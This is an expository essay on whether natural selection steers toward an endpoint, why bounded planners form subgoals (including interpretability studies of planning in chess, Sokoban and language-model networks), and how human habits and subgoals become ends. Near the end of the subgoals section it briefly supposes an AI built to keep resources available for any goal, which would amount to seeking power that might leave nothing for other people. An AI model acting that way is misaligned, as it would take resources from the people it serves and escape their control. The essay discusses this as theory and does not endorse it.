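Defectors always have a fitness 1 higher than cooperators, so they always become more common. If the population starts with almost all cooperators, mean fitness falls from about 4 to 2. Someone who took high mean fitness as the endpoint would have predicted a rise.

The theorem still holds, but it describes only part of the change in mean fitness. With equal numbers of each type, cooperators have a fitness of 2.5 and defectors 3.5, so the mean is 3. After one generation, the share of cooperators falls from 50% to 41.7%. If each type had kept its old fitness, the mean would have risen by 0.083, which is the variance of 0.25 divided by the mean of 3, as the theorem predicts. But with fewer cooperators, each individual's fitness is 0.25 lower, so mean fitness falls to 2.83.

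The geneticist George Price showed in 1972 that Fisher's theorem holds exactly for the first part of such a change. Fisher had attributed the second part to a deteriorating environment. Gardner thinks the first part is the one that matters, because it isolates the effect of selection and always points toward greater fitness. In his view, the fall in mean fitness refutes only the old idea that adaptations work for the good of the species.

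Birch objects that selection also causes the second part, because the environment in this game deteriorates as selection removes cooperators. He argues that saying selection would raise mean fitness if its own side effects didn't lower it just restates that selection raises mean fitness only when it has no such side effects. Birch seems right about mean fitness, but Gardner's main point is about individuals. Each defector leaves more offspring than it would by cooperating, which correctly predicts that defectors will spread.

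The fittest behaviour can also depend on what others do. In this game defecting is best against any population, but in many other games the best strategy changes as the population does. *Extending the range of additivity in using inclusive fitness* recommends asking how well a rare mutant would do against the incumbent strategy, which is stable if no mutant can do better against it. A ranking that depends on the population is harder to treat as an endpoint than a fixed ranking of outcomes, because selection keeps changing it.

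### Helping relatives

Now suppose that half the time an organism's partner is a relative that has inherited the same type from a shared parent, and otherwise a random member of the population. A cooperator's fitness is then 2.5 + 1.5p and a defector's is 2 + 1.5p. Cooperators are fitter whatever the value of p, so they spread, and mean fitness rises toward 4.

In 1964, the biologist William Hamilton explained such cases by showing that selection favours helping when c < br, where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the recipient and r is their genetic relatedness. Here c is 1 and b is 3, so help spreads when r is more than a third. The relatives meet this condition because their r is a half, while random partners have an r of 0. Relatedness measures how much more likely relatives are than random members of the population to share a variant. *Thou Art Godshatter* notes that chimpanzees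 share about 95% of a person's genes, but a sister counts as one-half related because any variation within the human species that one sibling carries has a 50% chance of being in the other.

Inclusive fitness turns this into a score for each individual. Gardner defines it as the individual's own fitness, minus everything that comes from its partners' actions, plus the relatedness-weighted effects of its own actions on its partners. In the game with random partners, a cooperator scores 1 and a defector scores 2, whatever p is. As defectors take over, average inclusive fitness rises from about 1 to 2, while the average number of offspring falls from 4 to 2. This example refuted mean fitness as selection's endpoint, but it fits inclusive fitness very well.

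But biologists disagree about how much to subtract. In recent papers, Lutz Fromhage and colleagues argue that inclusive fitness subtracts too much. They describe a species that breeds in pairs, where one partner can have two offspring only if the other helps. If we subtract all offspring that depend on a partner's help, the breeder scores 0 and the helper scores 2r, so every animal should prefer to help, which can't be right. They propose replacing inclusive fitness with "folk inclusive fitness", which also counts the help and harm an individual receives.

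Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, reply that this misreads Hamilton. They argue that we should subtract only the effects of differences between an individual's social surroundings and the population average. If every breeder in a species has a helper, a breeder's two offspring then still count towards its inclusive fitness. They also argue that folk inclusive fitness does not by itself predict what selection will favour, because it can count the same offspring more than once.

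Their definition changes the result of the earlier game. Because each individual's inclusive fitness includes the average amount of help, a defector is still ahead of a cooperator by 1, but average inclusive fitness now falls from 4 to 2 along with the number of offspring. The same type spreads under both definitions, but the average rises under only one of them. The claim that selection maximises average inclusive fitness therefore depends on which definition is used, while Hamilton's rule does not.

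### Competition that goes in circles

Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively (1996) found that natural selection did not settle on a stable outcome among side-blotched lizards in California, whose males come in three types with different throat colours. Orange-throated males are aggressive, hold large territories and take mates from blue-throated males. Yellow-throated males look like females and sneak matings in the large territories of orange males. Blue males guard their mates closely enough to keep yellow males away. Each type therefore spreads when the type it outcompetes is common, until the type that outcompetes it spreads in turn. Over six years, the frequencies of the three types rose and fell much as a rock-paper-scissors model predicted.

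Inclusive fitness is still a guide to each step, since the type that is spreading is the one leaving more offspring at the time. But the steps form a cycle with no endpoint. An observer could predict the cycle well, but naming a mix of throat colours as the goal wouldn't shorten the description.

Yudkowsky accepts this in *Optimization*, where he writes that when one version of a gene beats a second, which beats a third, which beats the first, we can't interpret the process as optimising while it goes around the cycle. He makes an exception for cases where the states along the way have high terminal value. A commenter suggested another exception: a prisoner who can choose food, water or a good book every few hours picks a different one each time. His choices go in a circle, but each one leaves him better off than if he had kept choosing the same thing. The lizards' cycle doesn't seem to have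 a similar benefit, because each change helps one male type only at the expense of another.

The concession applies only to throat colours and the mating tactics that go with them. The lizards' eyes and legs could still be improving, or holding steady near an optimum, while the colours cycle. It therefore makes more sense to ask whether selection is steering a particular trait than whether evolution as a whole has a goal.

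### Does selection maximise inclusive fitness?

The claim that selection steers toward inclusive fitness can mean two things. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes treating organisms as agents pursuing fitness from treating selection itself as an agent, a "Mother Nature" who chooses among variants. The wiki entry's phrase "evolution's implicit goal" is of the second kind, while most biologists who talk about purpose are describing organisms. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Okasha holds that one can apply without the other, so we can't assume that selection typically produces well-adapted organisms. Models in which it does so rely on restrictive assumptions that don't always hold.

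The most ambitious defence of the claim about organisms is the biologist Alan Grafen's Formal Darwinism project. Grafen starts with an equation of Price's for how an inherited score p changes in one generation:

Δp̄ = Cov(w, p) / w̄

Here w is an individual's fitness and the bars mark averages. The equation means that a heritable trait becomes more common to the extent that its bearers have above-average fitness. If we give the fitter type in this section's first example a score of 1 and the other type 0, the covariance is 0.025. Dividing it by 1.05 gives the rise of 2.4 percentage points, from 50% to 52.4%.

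Grafen connects this equation to the mathematics that economists use for rational choice, in which an agent picks the option with the highest value from a set. He proves that every individual has the best available trait if and only if there are no fitness differences for selection to act on and no available alternative would spread if it appeared. If individuals differ in fitness, the frequency of each gene changes in line with its covariance with fitness. Grafen later extended these results to social behaviour, where individuals appear to maximise inclusive fitness. He takes the results to support a general expectation of "something close to fitness maximization".

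Birch accepts the proofs but denies that they justify this expectation, because a population that meets Grafen's two conditions may still change. Suppose that organisms with one copy each of two gene variants, A and B, are the fittest, and that the whole population has this combination. Every individual has the best trait, so Grafen's conditions hold. But if they mate at random, a quarter of the next generation will have two copies of A and another quarter two copies of B, so only half will have the best trait.

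A population can also settle permanently at a point where the conditions fail. One copy of the sickle-cell gene protects people against malaria, while two copies cause severe anaemia. If fitness is 0.9 with no copies, 1 with one copy and 0.2 with two, the gene settles at a frequency of one in nine under random mating. Then 79% of people have no copy, 1% have two, and only 20% have one, the fittest combination. Mean fitness is nevertheless at its highest possible value for a population that mates at random. In the cooperation game, by contrast, every individual did the best it could while mean fitness fell to its lowest value.

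Grafen has repeatedly pointed out cases like these. His framework also assumes no mutations and doesn't yet deal fully with traits whose fitness depends on how common they are. Birch adds that the results hold equally for rock-paper-scissors competition and steady improvement, so we can't use them to determine which is more common in nature.

A different defence relies on much longer periods. The biologist Peter Hammerstein compared an evolving population to a streetcar that makes several temporary stops before its last one. The sickle-cell balance would be a temporary stop, because a mutation that protected against malaria without causing anaemia could spread and end it. At the last stop, every organism would be doing the best it could given what the others were doing. Birch thinks this may be the most that theory can offer, but a population reaches the last stop only if the right mutations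 occur and the environment stays the same for long enough, which theory can't guarantee.

The two sides have since moved closer. Levin and Grafen (2019), in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, accept that nobody has established the principle in full generality, and that other quantities, such as the number of offspring, predict changes in gene frequencies in a wider range of models. They defend inclusive fitness as a practical framework without which the study of social behaviour would be more or less impossible. Wild and West also call it an approximation, but an "incredibly useful" one. In *Inclusive Fitness as a Criterion for Improvement* (2019), Birch distinguishes fitness as a predictor of gene frequencies from fitness as a standard for judging whether a trait has improved, so a single quantity doesn't have to serve both purposes.

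The wiki's statement about evolution's implicit goal therefore seems too strong as a general truth. Birch's proposal for biology is more useful for the endpoint view. He suggests reasoning backwards from traits that are already close to the best available. If selection maximises fitness only under special conditions, those conditions probably held while such a trait evolved, and biologists can look for evidence that they did. On this approach, selection has an endpoint for some traits in some periods, and biologists have to establish each case separately.

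## Why planners with limited computation form subgoals

AIXI does not need subgoals because Hutter gives it unlimited computing power. A planner that has to stop calculating and act must skip most of the calculations AIXI would do. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* treats instrumental value as a way to help it do this.

### What it costs to search

A planner that can take any of 10 actions at each of 20 steps has 10<sup>20</sup> possible action sequences. Checking them all at a million per second would take about three million years.

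Suppose the world has only 1,000 states, each action leads from a state to exactly one next state, and nothing about the past matters beyond the current state. The planner can start from the last step and work backward, as in the trip for chocolate. At each of the 20 steps it considers 10 actions in each of 1,000 states, so it needs 1,000 × 10 × 20 = 200,000 evaluations, which take a fifth of a second at the same speed. This saves computation because a huge number of sequences pass through the same state, and the planner works out only once what can follow from it. In the process it assigns a value to every state at every step, for a total of 20,000 values.

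The saving remains when actions have uncertain results. Each evaluation may then have to average over all 1,000 next states, but that still makes only 200 million calculations. The saving disappears when there are too many states. If describing the world takes 100 yes-or-no facts, there are 2<sup>100</sup> (about 10<sup>30</sup>) states, and going through them all takes longer than listing the sequences. The saving also disappears if everything about the past matters, as it does for AIXI, because no two sequences then lead to the same state and each needs its own calculation.

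Working backward produces instrumental values but not subgoals, because the planner assigns a value to every state without choosing a state to aim for. Choosing one lets it ignore most of the others. If the planner knows that a good plan will have the car keys in hand by step 10, it can look for a 10-step route to the keys and then a 10-step route from there.

| Method | Sequences or evaluations |
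|---|---|
| List every 20-step sequence | 10<sup>20</sup> |
| Aim for one known waypoint, at step 10 | 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> |
| Aim for three known waypoints, at steps 5, 10 and 15 | 400,000 |
| Work backward over 1,000 states | 200,000 |

The computation needed to aim for waypoints doesn't grow with the number of states, as it does when working backward over every state. The planner does have to find the waypoints, but even if it tried 1,000 candidates for the one at step 10, it would check 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> sequences, five million times fewer than the full list.

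Planning through subgoals can go wrong in two ways. The best plan may not pass through any subgoal the planner thought of. The planner also solves each part separately, so its solution to one part may ruin the next. For example, if the goal is to drive somewhere, the quickest way into the car might be to break it open with a steam shovel, which would leave the car undriveable.

### A world model is not yet a plan

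A system can also avoid planning if something else has already worked out what it should do. With a table that lists the best action for each of 1,000 states, a system needs no subgoals. An animal's taste for sugar works similarly. This approach becomes difficult when the system has to pursue many different goals, because it needs a separate table for each one.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent that is good at enough goals must at least encode how its environment works. They assume the following:

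- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and its probabilities don't change over time. The agent can get from any state to any other, and it can see which state it is in.
- The agent receives a goal as input, and always takes the same action given the same goal and history.
- A goal is a sequence of up to n conditions to meet in order, or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

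Let P be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another. Someone who knows only how the agent responds to different goals can then compute an estimate P̂ that satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 when n is 101 and 0.0075 when n is 10,001. The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. For P = 0.01 and n = 101, the bound is 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent may not have learned that the event can happen.

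In the proof, we offer the agent bets. Suppose a robot can push a door that opens 70% of the time and then swings shut. We let the robot choose between two goals for 100 pushes, having the door open at most k times or having it open more than k times. Its first action commits it to one of them. A perfect agent chooses the more likely outcome, so it picks "more than k" up to k = 69 and "at most k" from k = 70. We can infer the 70% from the point where it switches. A less reliable agent may switch a little early or late, which is why the error depends on δ.

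Richens and colleagues also prove that the result doesn't extend to agents that are optimal only for goals they must reach at the next step. Nobody can recover the probabilities from such an agent's choices.

They tested the recovery method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agent failed completely at some goals, so it did not meet the theorem's conditions, but the average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agent learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and to environments that the agent sees only in part. For random choices, the proof requires δ to be below a half, and the estimate is less accurate.

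The world model gives the probability that the door will open, but an open door is a subgoal only if the robot tries to bring it about for the sake of something else. Richens and colleagues point out that they have proved only that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. The goals in the proof do contain steps, such as pushing the door 100 times, but the person testing the robot includes them in the task, and the robot does not come up with them as a means to an end.

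The robot could in principle look up all its bets in an enormous table, but Cifuentes notes that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with their length, so an agent with limited memory would soon have to work out some of its answers as it needed them. That makes some kind of planning likely, though it need not involve subgoals, since AIXI plans without them.

### Plans inside trained networks

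Researchers have looked directly for plans in what neural networks compute before they act. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. The full engine searches through future positions, but they used only the network that proposes moves, which processes each position once. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker one did not.

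Each puzzle's solution has at least three moves: the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's follow-up. For each puzzle, the researchers made a slightly altered board and copied the network's internal activity on that board, one square at a time, into its run on the original. In the tenth of 15 layers, copying the square where the follow-up would land had an average effect equivalent to cutting the correct first move's probability from 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the square where the first move lands, the next most influential square had an effect equivalent to a drop from 50% to about 37%. The researchers also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads information from a network's activity. It identified the follow-up 92% of the time, compared with 15% in a copy of the network with random weights.

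The puzzles were unusually hard, chosen to make look-ahead likely, and the experiments followed only one line of play in each. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later found that the same network could process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and seemed to consider several lines, though this varied greatly between positions.

These results show that the network represents waypoints and uses them to choose a move. They don't show that it aims for those waypoints, since it could be predicting what follows each move and comparing the outcomes, which requires no subgoals.

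In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that had learned the game through trial and error, without a built-in model of it. They counted the agent as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence its actions.

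Probes showed that the agent represented, for each square, the direction from which it would next step onto the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Together these predictions often traced a complete route from each box to a target. When the agent had to wait five steps before moving, the routes became more accurate.

They then changed these representations to test whether the agent's behaviour would change to match. They designed 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short way or a long way, and 200 in which it could push a box a short way or a long way. When its representations were left unchanged, the agent took the short way. The table shows how often changing one layer made it take the long way, compared with changes of similar size in random directions.

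| Layer changed | Long walk | Long walk, random change | Long push | Long push, random change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The agent seemed to extend its routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes how another network of the same design does this. Some channels in its memory store a direction of movement for each square, and learned weights extend a route one square at a time from either end. If a route runs into a wall, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, which lets a different route form.

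Erasing the stored contents of the 59 channels that held routes cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing those of the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen route channels still cut the share by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar results in four more networks.

It seems fair to call these squares subgoals. The network represents a square as somewhere to push a box because a target lies beyond it, and drops the square when the route is blocked. Working backward from the target also matches Yudkowsky's description of how instrumental values arise. The network learned to do this from training on puzzles, without being programmed to. But Bush and colleagues note that it is still unknown whether agents in general learn to plan in every kind of environment.

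The results for language models are weaker. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, count a model as planning a word only if its representation of the word causes the model to write that word later and to choose earlier words that fit it. For example, a model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" should write "an" if it is going to write "accountant". They tested Qwen-3 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. The two smallest always chose "a", while the largest correctly chose "an" more than 80% of the time. Suppressing the largest model's features for the planned word made "an" less likely.

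When the same models wrote rhyming couplets, they often identified a rhyme early but seldom shaped the line toward it. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) found that probes could predict the coming rhyme at the line break in the larger models of three families. Replacing the activity at the line break with activity from a couplet that had a different rhyme changed the rhyme up to 63% of the time in Gemma-3-27B, but had almost no effect in the largest Qwen and Llama models tested. Those models took the rhyme from the last word of the first line instead. A subgoal that researchers can detect inside a system may therefore have no effect on what the system does. Both studies concern planning that a model doesn't write down, but a model that reasons in text can also state its subgoals there.

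A network can work out a good plan and then not follow it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reports 8,648 puzzles in which Leela's middle layers selected the winning move but its final output was a different move. The look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues found was working normally in these puzzles. Most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, which the last layers usually replaced with a quieter move. Counteracting the last layers' bias toward safe play led the network to find the winning move in 71.7% of the puzzles. Someone who predicted the network's next move from the plan in its middle layers would have been wrong in all of these puzzles, which gives some support to defining a system's end by where it steers.

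### Whether instrumental goals are a different kind of thing

If subgoals only save computation, they should add nothing to the end they serve. In January 2025, the AI alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell argued that instrumental goals differ in kind from terminal goals because they come with implicit constraints not to wreck other subgoals.

In one example, a person's only goal is to bake a chocolate cake, and they don't care if the oven melts once the cake is done. They have no cocoa powder, so they go out to get some. While getting it, they must preserve the oven, the eggs and the milk, because the cake still needs them. Their subgoal is therefore to get cocoa without spoiling the other steps.

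In their other example, a chef whose only goal is a restaurant's long-term success bakes the cake because a customer ordered it. The chef doesn't know what later customers will order, so the constraints protect ingredients and tools for many possible dishes. Other chefs are also working, so the chef has to put the eggs back where the others will look for them. Wentworth and Lorell think such constraints resemble corrigibility, the property of an AI that lets people correct it or shut it down.

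The examples show that a subgoal differs from a smaller terminal goal. Suppose a fast route to the cocoa succeeds 95% of the time but has a 50% chance of breaking the only eggs, while a careful route succeeds 90% of the time and keeps the eggs safe. The fast route would be better if cocoa were the terminal goal. But if the terminal goal is the cake and nothing else can go wrong, the fast route has a 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475 chance of producing it, while the careful route has a 0.9 chance.

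This is still consistent with the claim that instrumental values are only shortcuts. A planner that compared complete plans would choose the careful route without a constraint, because the broken eggs would already count against the fast route. A planner that considers the cocoa separately leaves out the eggs, and the constraint makes up for that omission.

*Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* recommends falling back on the full calculation when a shortcut fails, but the restaurant example shows that a planner may be unable to do so. The chef can't do that calculation for every order that might ever come in. He has nothing better to use than a rule such as "put the eggs back", even though the rule is still only a means to the restaurant's success.

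Wentworth and Lorell also propose a mind with no terminal goal. They reason that such a mind must handle subgoals within subgoals anyway, so it may not need a different kind of goal at the top. It would pursue instrumental goals and respect the constraints that come with them.

This proposal conflicts with the shortcut view. One commenter pictured goals as points, with arrows from each goal to the goals it serves. No arrow leaves a terminal goal, so if a mind has a finite number of goals and none is terminal, some of the arrows must form a loop, as when it wants A for the sake of B and B for the sake of A. Suppose A leads to B nine times in ten, and B leads to A equally often. If neither has value except through the other, then V(A) = 0.9 × V(B) and V(B) = 0.9 × V(A), and the only solution is V(A) = V(B) = 0. On the shortcut view, then, a mind without a terminal goal would have no reason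 to prefer anything. Wentworth and Lorell would need instrumental goals to have some force of their own. The cake and restaurant examples don't show that they do, because the constraints in both come from a terminal goal.

Max Harms, another AI alignment researcher, objected that such an agent would have no reason to respect other people's ends. This seems right, because the chefs leave each other's eggs alone only because they work for the same restaurant. The argument gives them no reason to leave a rival restaurant's eggs alone. An AI would treat people as fellow chefs only if it shared their end or had a separate reason to care about it, and either of these looks like the terminal goal that the proposal removes.

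An engineer might instead build the agent to keep resources available for whatever goals might arise. If it did this reliably, keeping them available would be its terminal value on the endpoint view, even if it was designed with only instrumental goals. It would be pursuing something close to what Turner and colleagues define as power. Whether it left any resources for other people would depend on whose goals it was keeping them for.

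## How human subgoals become ends

People form subgoals because they can't calculate everything, but they sometimes keep wanting something after the reason for wanting it has gone. Someone may keep working long after earning enough to retire, or crave sugar on a full stomach. The worker may well have started for the money, but the taste for sugar came from evolution, not from anyone's plan to reproduce.

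### Drives that once served fitness

*Thou Art Godshatter* points out that before the twentieth century nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive genetic fitness. Early humans therefore couldn't have wanted food and sex as steps toward it. They wanted them anyway, because ancestors with these drives had left more descendants.

According to Yudkowsky, selection worked through reward signals in the brain. A useful signal has to come soon enough after the behaviour for the animal to learn from it, and it has to correlate with reproduction in the long run. The taste of an apple meets both conditions, and the animal only has to learn how to get more apples.

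When human ancestors evolved general planning, they used it to get the rewards they already sought. Yudkowsky imagines an engineer who has just invented a general planner and would replace the old drives with one goal, fitness, and a list of facts, such as that fatty food usually helps. A person built like this would lose interest in sweets once they became harmful, and would have sex only to have children. But selection can't redesign a whole brain at once, and adding planning to the existing drives was a much smaller change.

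The engineer's design would also have required knowledge that no early human had. Biologists have only recently begun to understand the full range of things that affect reproductive success, such as helping others who later return the favour. Yudkowsky thinks an agent that tried to maximise its fitness without this knowledge would fail badly, but someone who resents being cheated can manage without it.

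Contraception prevents sex from leading to reproduction, the original function of the sex drive, but people who know this still want sex. If they had wanted it only as a means to having children, they would lose interest, just as a shopper loses interest in car keys they no longer need.

Many couples use contraception to delay or space births, so its use doesn't show that people are indifferent to having children. Nor does it show that sex is a terminal value, because people may want sex for pleasure or closeness. In that case, pleasure or closeness is the end, and people still don't want it for the sake of fitness.

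The wiki's name for this change, "subgoal stomp", is misleading. Selection has no subgoals, and no human ancestor first wanted sex for the sake of fitness and later came to want it for its own sake. Sex was a means to reproduction only in the sense that it caused reproduction. Each generation is born with a desire for sex itself, or develops one.

### Motives that outlast their origins

The AI Alignment Forum's wiki entry also observes that people seem to adopt different values at different points in life. Inherited drives can't fully explain why one person comes to love the sea and another money.

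In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, the psychologist Gordon Allport (1937) gave an influential account of how subgoals become ends. He argued that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but become independent of them, which he called "functional autonomy". One of his examples is a former sailor who longs for the sea. The man may first have gone to sea to earn a living, but he is now a wealthy banker and the longing is as strong as ever. Another is a craftsman who still insists on doing a job properly when neither his income nor anyone's praise depends on it, and even when it costs him money.

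Allport thought the link between such a motive and its origin was historical. The need for wages explains how the sailor came to love the sea, but it no longer sustains that love. His view opposed theories that treated adult motives as disguised forms of a few basic needs or instincts.

It is hard to tell from a life story whether a motive has changed in this way. Suppose each voyage gave the young sailor wages worth 10 to him, pleasure worth 3 and hardship worth −8. He would not have gone without the wages, because the hardship outweighed the pleasure. Once he is rich, he can sail in comfort, where the hardship is only −1, so the pleasure alone is reason enough to go. He values sailing exactly as much as before, even though he seems to have gone from sailing for money to sailing for its own sake.

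To show functional autonomy, we would have to know that he once cared about the sea only for the wages, and he may not remember his early motives accurately. An experimenter has an advantage because she can choose an action the subject has little other reason to perform and decide what reward it earns.

### Making the reward worthless

In an outcome-devaluation experiment, an animal or person learns an action that earns a reward. The experimenter then makes the reward worthless and checks whether the subject still performs the action. *Investigating habits* explains that the action should change with the value of its outcome if it depends on expecting that outcome, but not if it is an inflexible response to a stimulus.

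In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and gave them a second kind for free. They then paired the earned pellets for some rats, and the free pellets for others, with lithium chloride, a drug that causes nausea, until the rats avoided them. When the rats returned to the lever, those averse to the earned pellets pressed less than those averse to the free ones. Both groups had been ill, so illness alone can't explain the difference.

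The rats received no pellets during this test. Otherwise, a rat might have stopped pressing just because each press produced a nasty pellet. Without pellets, it had to combine two things it had learned separately, that pressing the lever produced these pellets and that these pellets were now bad.

Adams reported in 1982 that the effect of devaluing a food reward depended on how much rats had practised pressing a lever for it. Rats that had made 100 rewarded presses pressed less after the food lost its value, while those that had made 500 pressed about as much as rats whose food was still good. The usual interpretation is that the extra practice had turned the action into a habit, which the sight of the lever could trigger without any expectation of food.

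Experimenters can also keep the reward's value the same and change whether the action leads to it. *A Unified Theoretical Framework for Cognitive Sequencing* reports that heavily trained animals seem insensitive to this change too, while moderately trained rats adapt easily.

After moderate training, people behave much like the moderately trained rats. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* describes an experiment by Valentin and colleagues in which people learned two actions, each of which earned a different food. They then ate one food until they no longer wanted it. In a test without food, they cut back on the action that had earned that food but not on the other.

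In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues found that longer training could make people behave like Adams's heavily trained rats. Their participants pressed buttons for sweet or savoury snacks, some for one day and others for three, and then ate one of the snacks until they were tired of it. The one-day group pressed less for that snack afterwards, but the three-day group did not.

Other researchers have had trouble getting this result. De Wit and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, reported five experiments in which more training failed to produce stronger habits:

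- Two used tasks in which people learned to avoid an unpleasant outcome.
- One used a "slips-of-action" task, in which people learn responses that earn rewards, hear that some of the rewards no longer count, and have to hold back the responses that earn them.
- Two were separate attempts to repeat Tricomi and colleagues' experiment.

Two other teams also failed to replicate the 2009 finding, according to *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023). That study trained people with a phone game instead of in a laboratory. This time, participants who trained for longer were less sensitive to devaluation, as the theory predicts.

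But the participants who engaged most with the game were more likely to stay goal-directed, even though they had more practice and earned more rewards. If repetition alone turned actions into habits, we would expect the opposite. Perhaps people who pay close attention to what they are doing keep its purpose in mind.

*Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) describes a task that can bring out inflexible responses in about an hour. The researchers had to exclude about half the participants in the first version of the task. Adding a small penalty for wrong answers cut exclusions to about 30%, but made the effect of extra training slightly less reliable. They had not yet checked whether people who respond inflexibly in the task have stronger habits in everyday life.

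A person may also keep responding because the devaluation didn't work. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, argue that this can lead researchers to mistake goal-directed actions for habits. In *Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control*, people collected gold and silver coins in virtual piggy banks and then learned that one of the banks was full. Someone who keeps collecting coins for the full bank in such an experiment may be acting out of habit, but she may also have forgotten the instruction or enjoy collecting coins whether or not they are worth anything.

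The evidence that practice makes an action independent of its reward is fairly strong for rats and mixed for people. Some human experiments failed to find this effect, but that doesn't show that people lack habits. A few days of pressing buttons is very little practice compared with years of driving the same route to work, and people in a laboratory know someone is watching how they respond.

### Why a habit is not yet an end

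A devaluation experiment tests whether the original reward still controls an action. If it doesn't, the subject may want something else or nothing in particular, and the experiment can't distinguish the two. A coin collector who acts from habit and one who enjoys collecting would both appear habitual.

We could do this by blocking the usual action while leaving another way to get the same result. Suppose a man drives to a café every Saturday because it sells his favourite cake, and the café stops baking it.

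| Why he drives there | The café stops selling the cake | The café moves to another street |
|---|---|---|
| For the cake | He stops going | He goes to the new address if it has the cake |
| Out of habit | He sets off anyway, at least at first | He sets off for the old address |
| He has come to like the café | He keeps going | He goes to the new address |

The second and third men both still set off once the cake is gone, but only the third has acquired a new end. He would look up the new address, set out earlier if the journey took longer, and perhaps give up something else he liked to go. The second man would turn round as soon as he noticed his mistake, and might be annoyed with himself.

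A habit is therefore closer to a stored instrumental value that the brain has failed to update, like the "quasi-terminal value" proposed in the comments on Yudkowsky's post. It persists because nothing has triggered a recalculation. When the man remembers that the cake has gone, he quickly recalculates and no longer has a reason to make the trip. The same reminder makes no difference to someone who likes the café, because the cake is no longer his reason for going.

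The rats in Adams's experiment didn't show that they wanted to press levers. To show that, they would have had to do something new to reach a lever, such as learning a route to one, with no prospect of food. Allport's banker would pass a test of this kind if he bought a boat or moved to the coast, because these would be new plans that had little in common with his work as a sailor.

Habits may still help to produce new ends. A man who first went to a café for the cake, and keeps going out of habit after the cake runs out, has more chances to make friends there than one who stops going. But if he comes to value the café, it is because of the friends he makes, and the habit only gives him the chance to meet them.

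### Whether any value is terminal

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argues in a comment that the distinction between terminal and instrumental goals is confused. He wrote it after November 2023, since one reply alludes to the upheaval on OpenAI's board that month.

He starts with an analogy. Suppose we tried to sort genes into instrumental ones, which help an organism reproduce, and terminal ones, which are the "payload" that the others exist to pass on. We might choose genes that hardly ever change, such as those for chlorophyll in plants, as the terminal ones. We would then predict that the plant's other genes would evolve in ways that help pass on the chlorophyll genes, and this is what we see.

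Yet Ngo says there are no terminal genes. Some genes evolved first, and later ones came to depend on them. Evolution could in principle replace the chlorophyll genes, but it is hard to find a change that would replace them without breaking everything that depends on them. The chlorophyll genes look like the purpose of the whole system only because they are hard to replace.

Ngo thinks human values build up in the same way. Children start with a few early values and develop strategies for satisfying them. These strategies "become crystallized" and lead to further strategies. We can then describe someone's goals by which ones have power over others and which are easiest to replace, without treating any as terminal. He thinks we mainly need the distinction between terminal and instrumental goals to describe people who have reshaped their own goals to fit it.

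One critic objected that the gene is a better unit of analysis than the evolution of a species. An organism is a temporary coalition of genes that mostly benefit from the same things, but a gene that can spread at the expense of the others will do so. Gene drives, for example, get themselves into more than the usual half of an organism's offspring. On this view, every gene is its own payload, including the genes for chlorophyll. But the critic agreed that some layers of genes are older and more stable than others. Ngo's claim about people depends on that part of the analogy, so the objection weakens it only slightly.

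A more serious objection is that instrumental goals, unlike terminal ones, depend on beliefs. Someone may eat spinach only because they think it is healthy, and if that belief is false, their goal of eating spinach is mistaken. Liking chocolate for its taste requires no such belief, so it can't be mistaken in that way. A chocolate lover may even believe that chocolate is bad for them, which gives them an instrumental reason to avoid something they want terminally.

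Being hard to replace seems to be different from being valued for its own sake. A surgeon's hand-washing is very hard to replace, because her training, her equipment and the hospital's routines all depend on it. But she does it to prevent infection, and would see no point in it if it prevented none. In contrast, she may like a song for its own sake and still tire of it within a month.

Ngo's own account also seems to depend on the distinction between instrumental and terminal goals. When he says that a strategy crystallises, he probably means that it once depended on a belief about what it would achieve and now depends on that belief less or not at all. If so, the goal is "instrumental" before the change and "terminal" after it.

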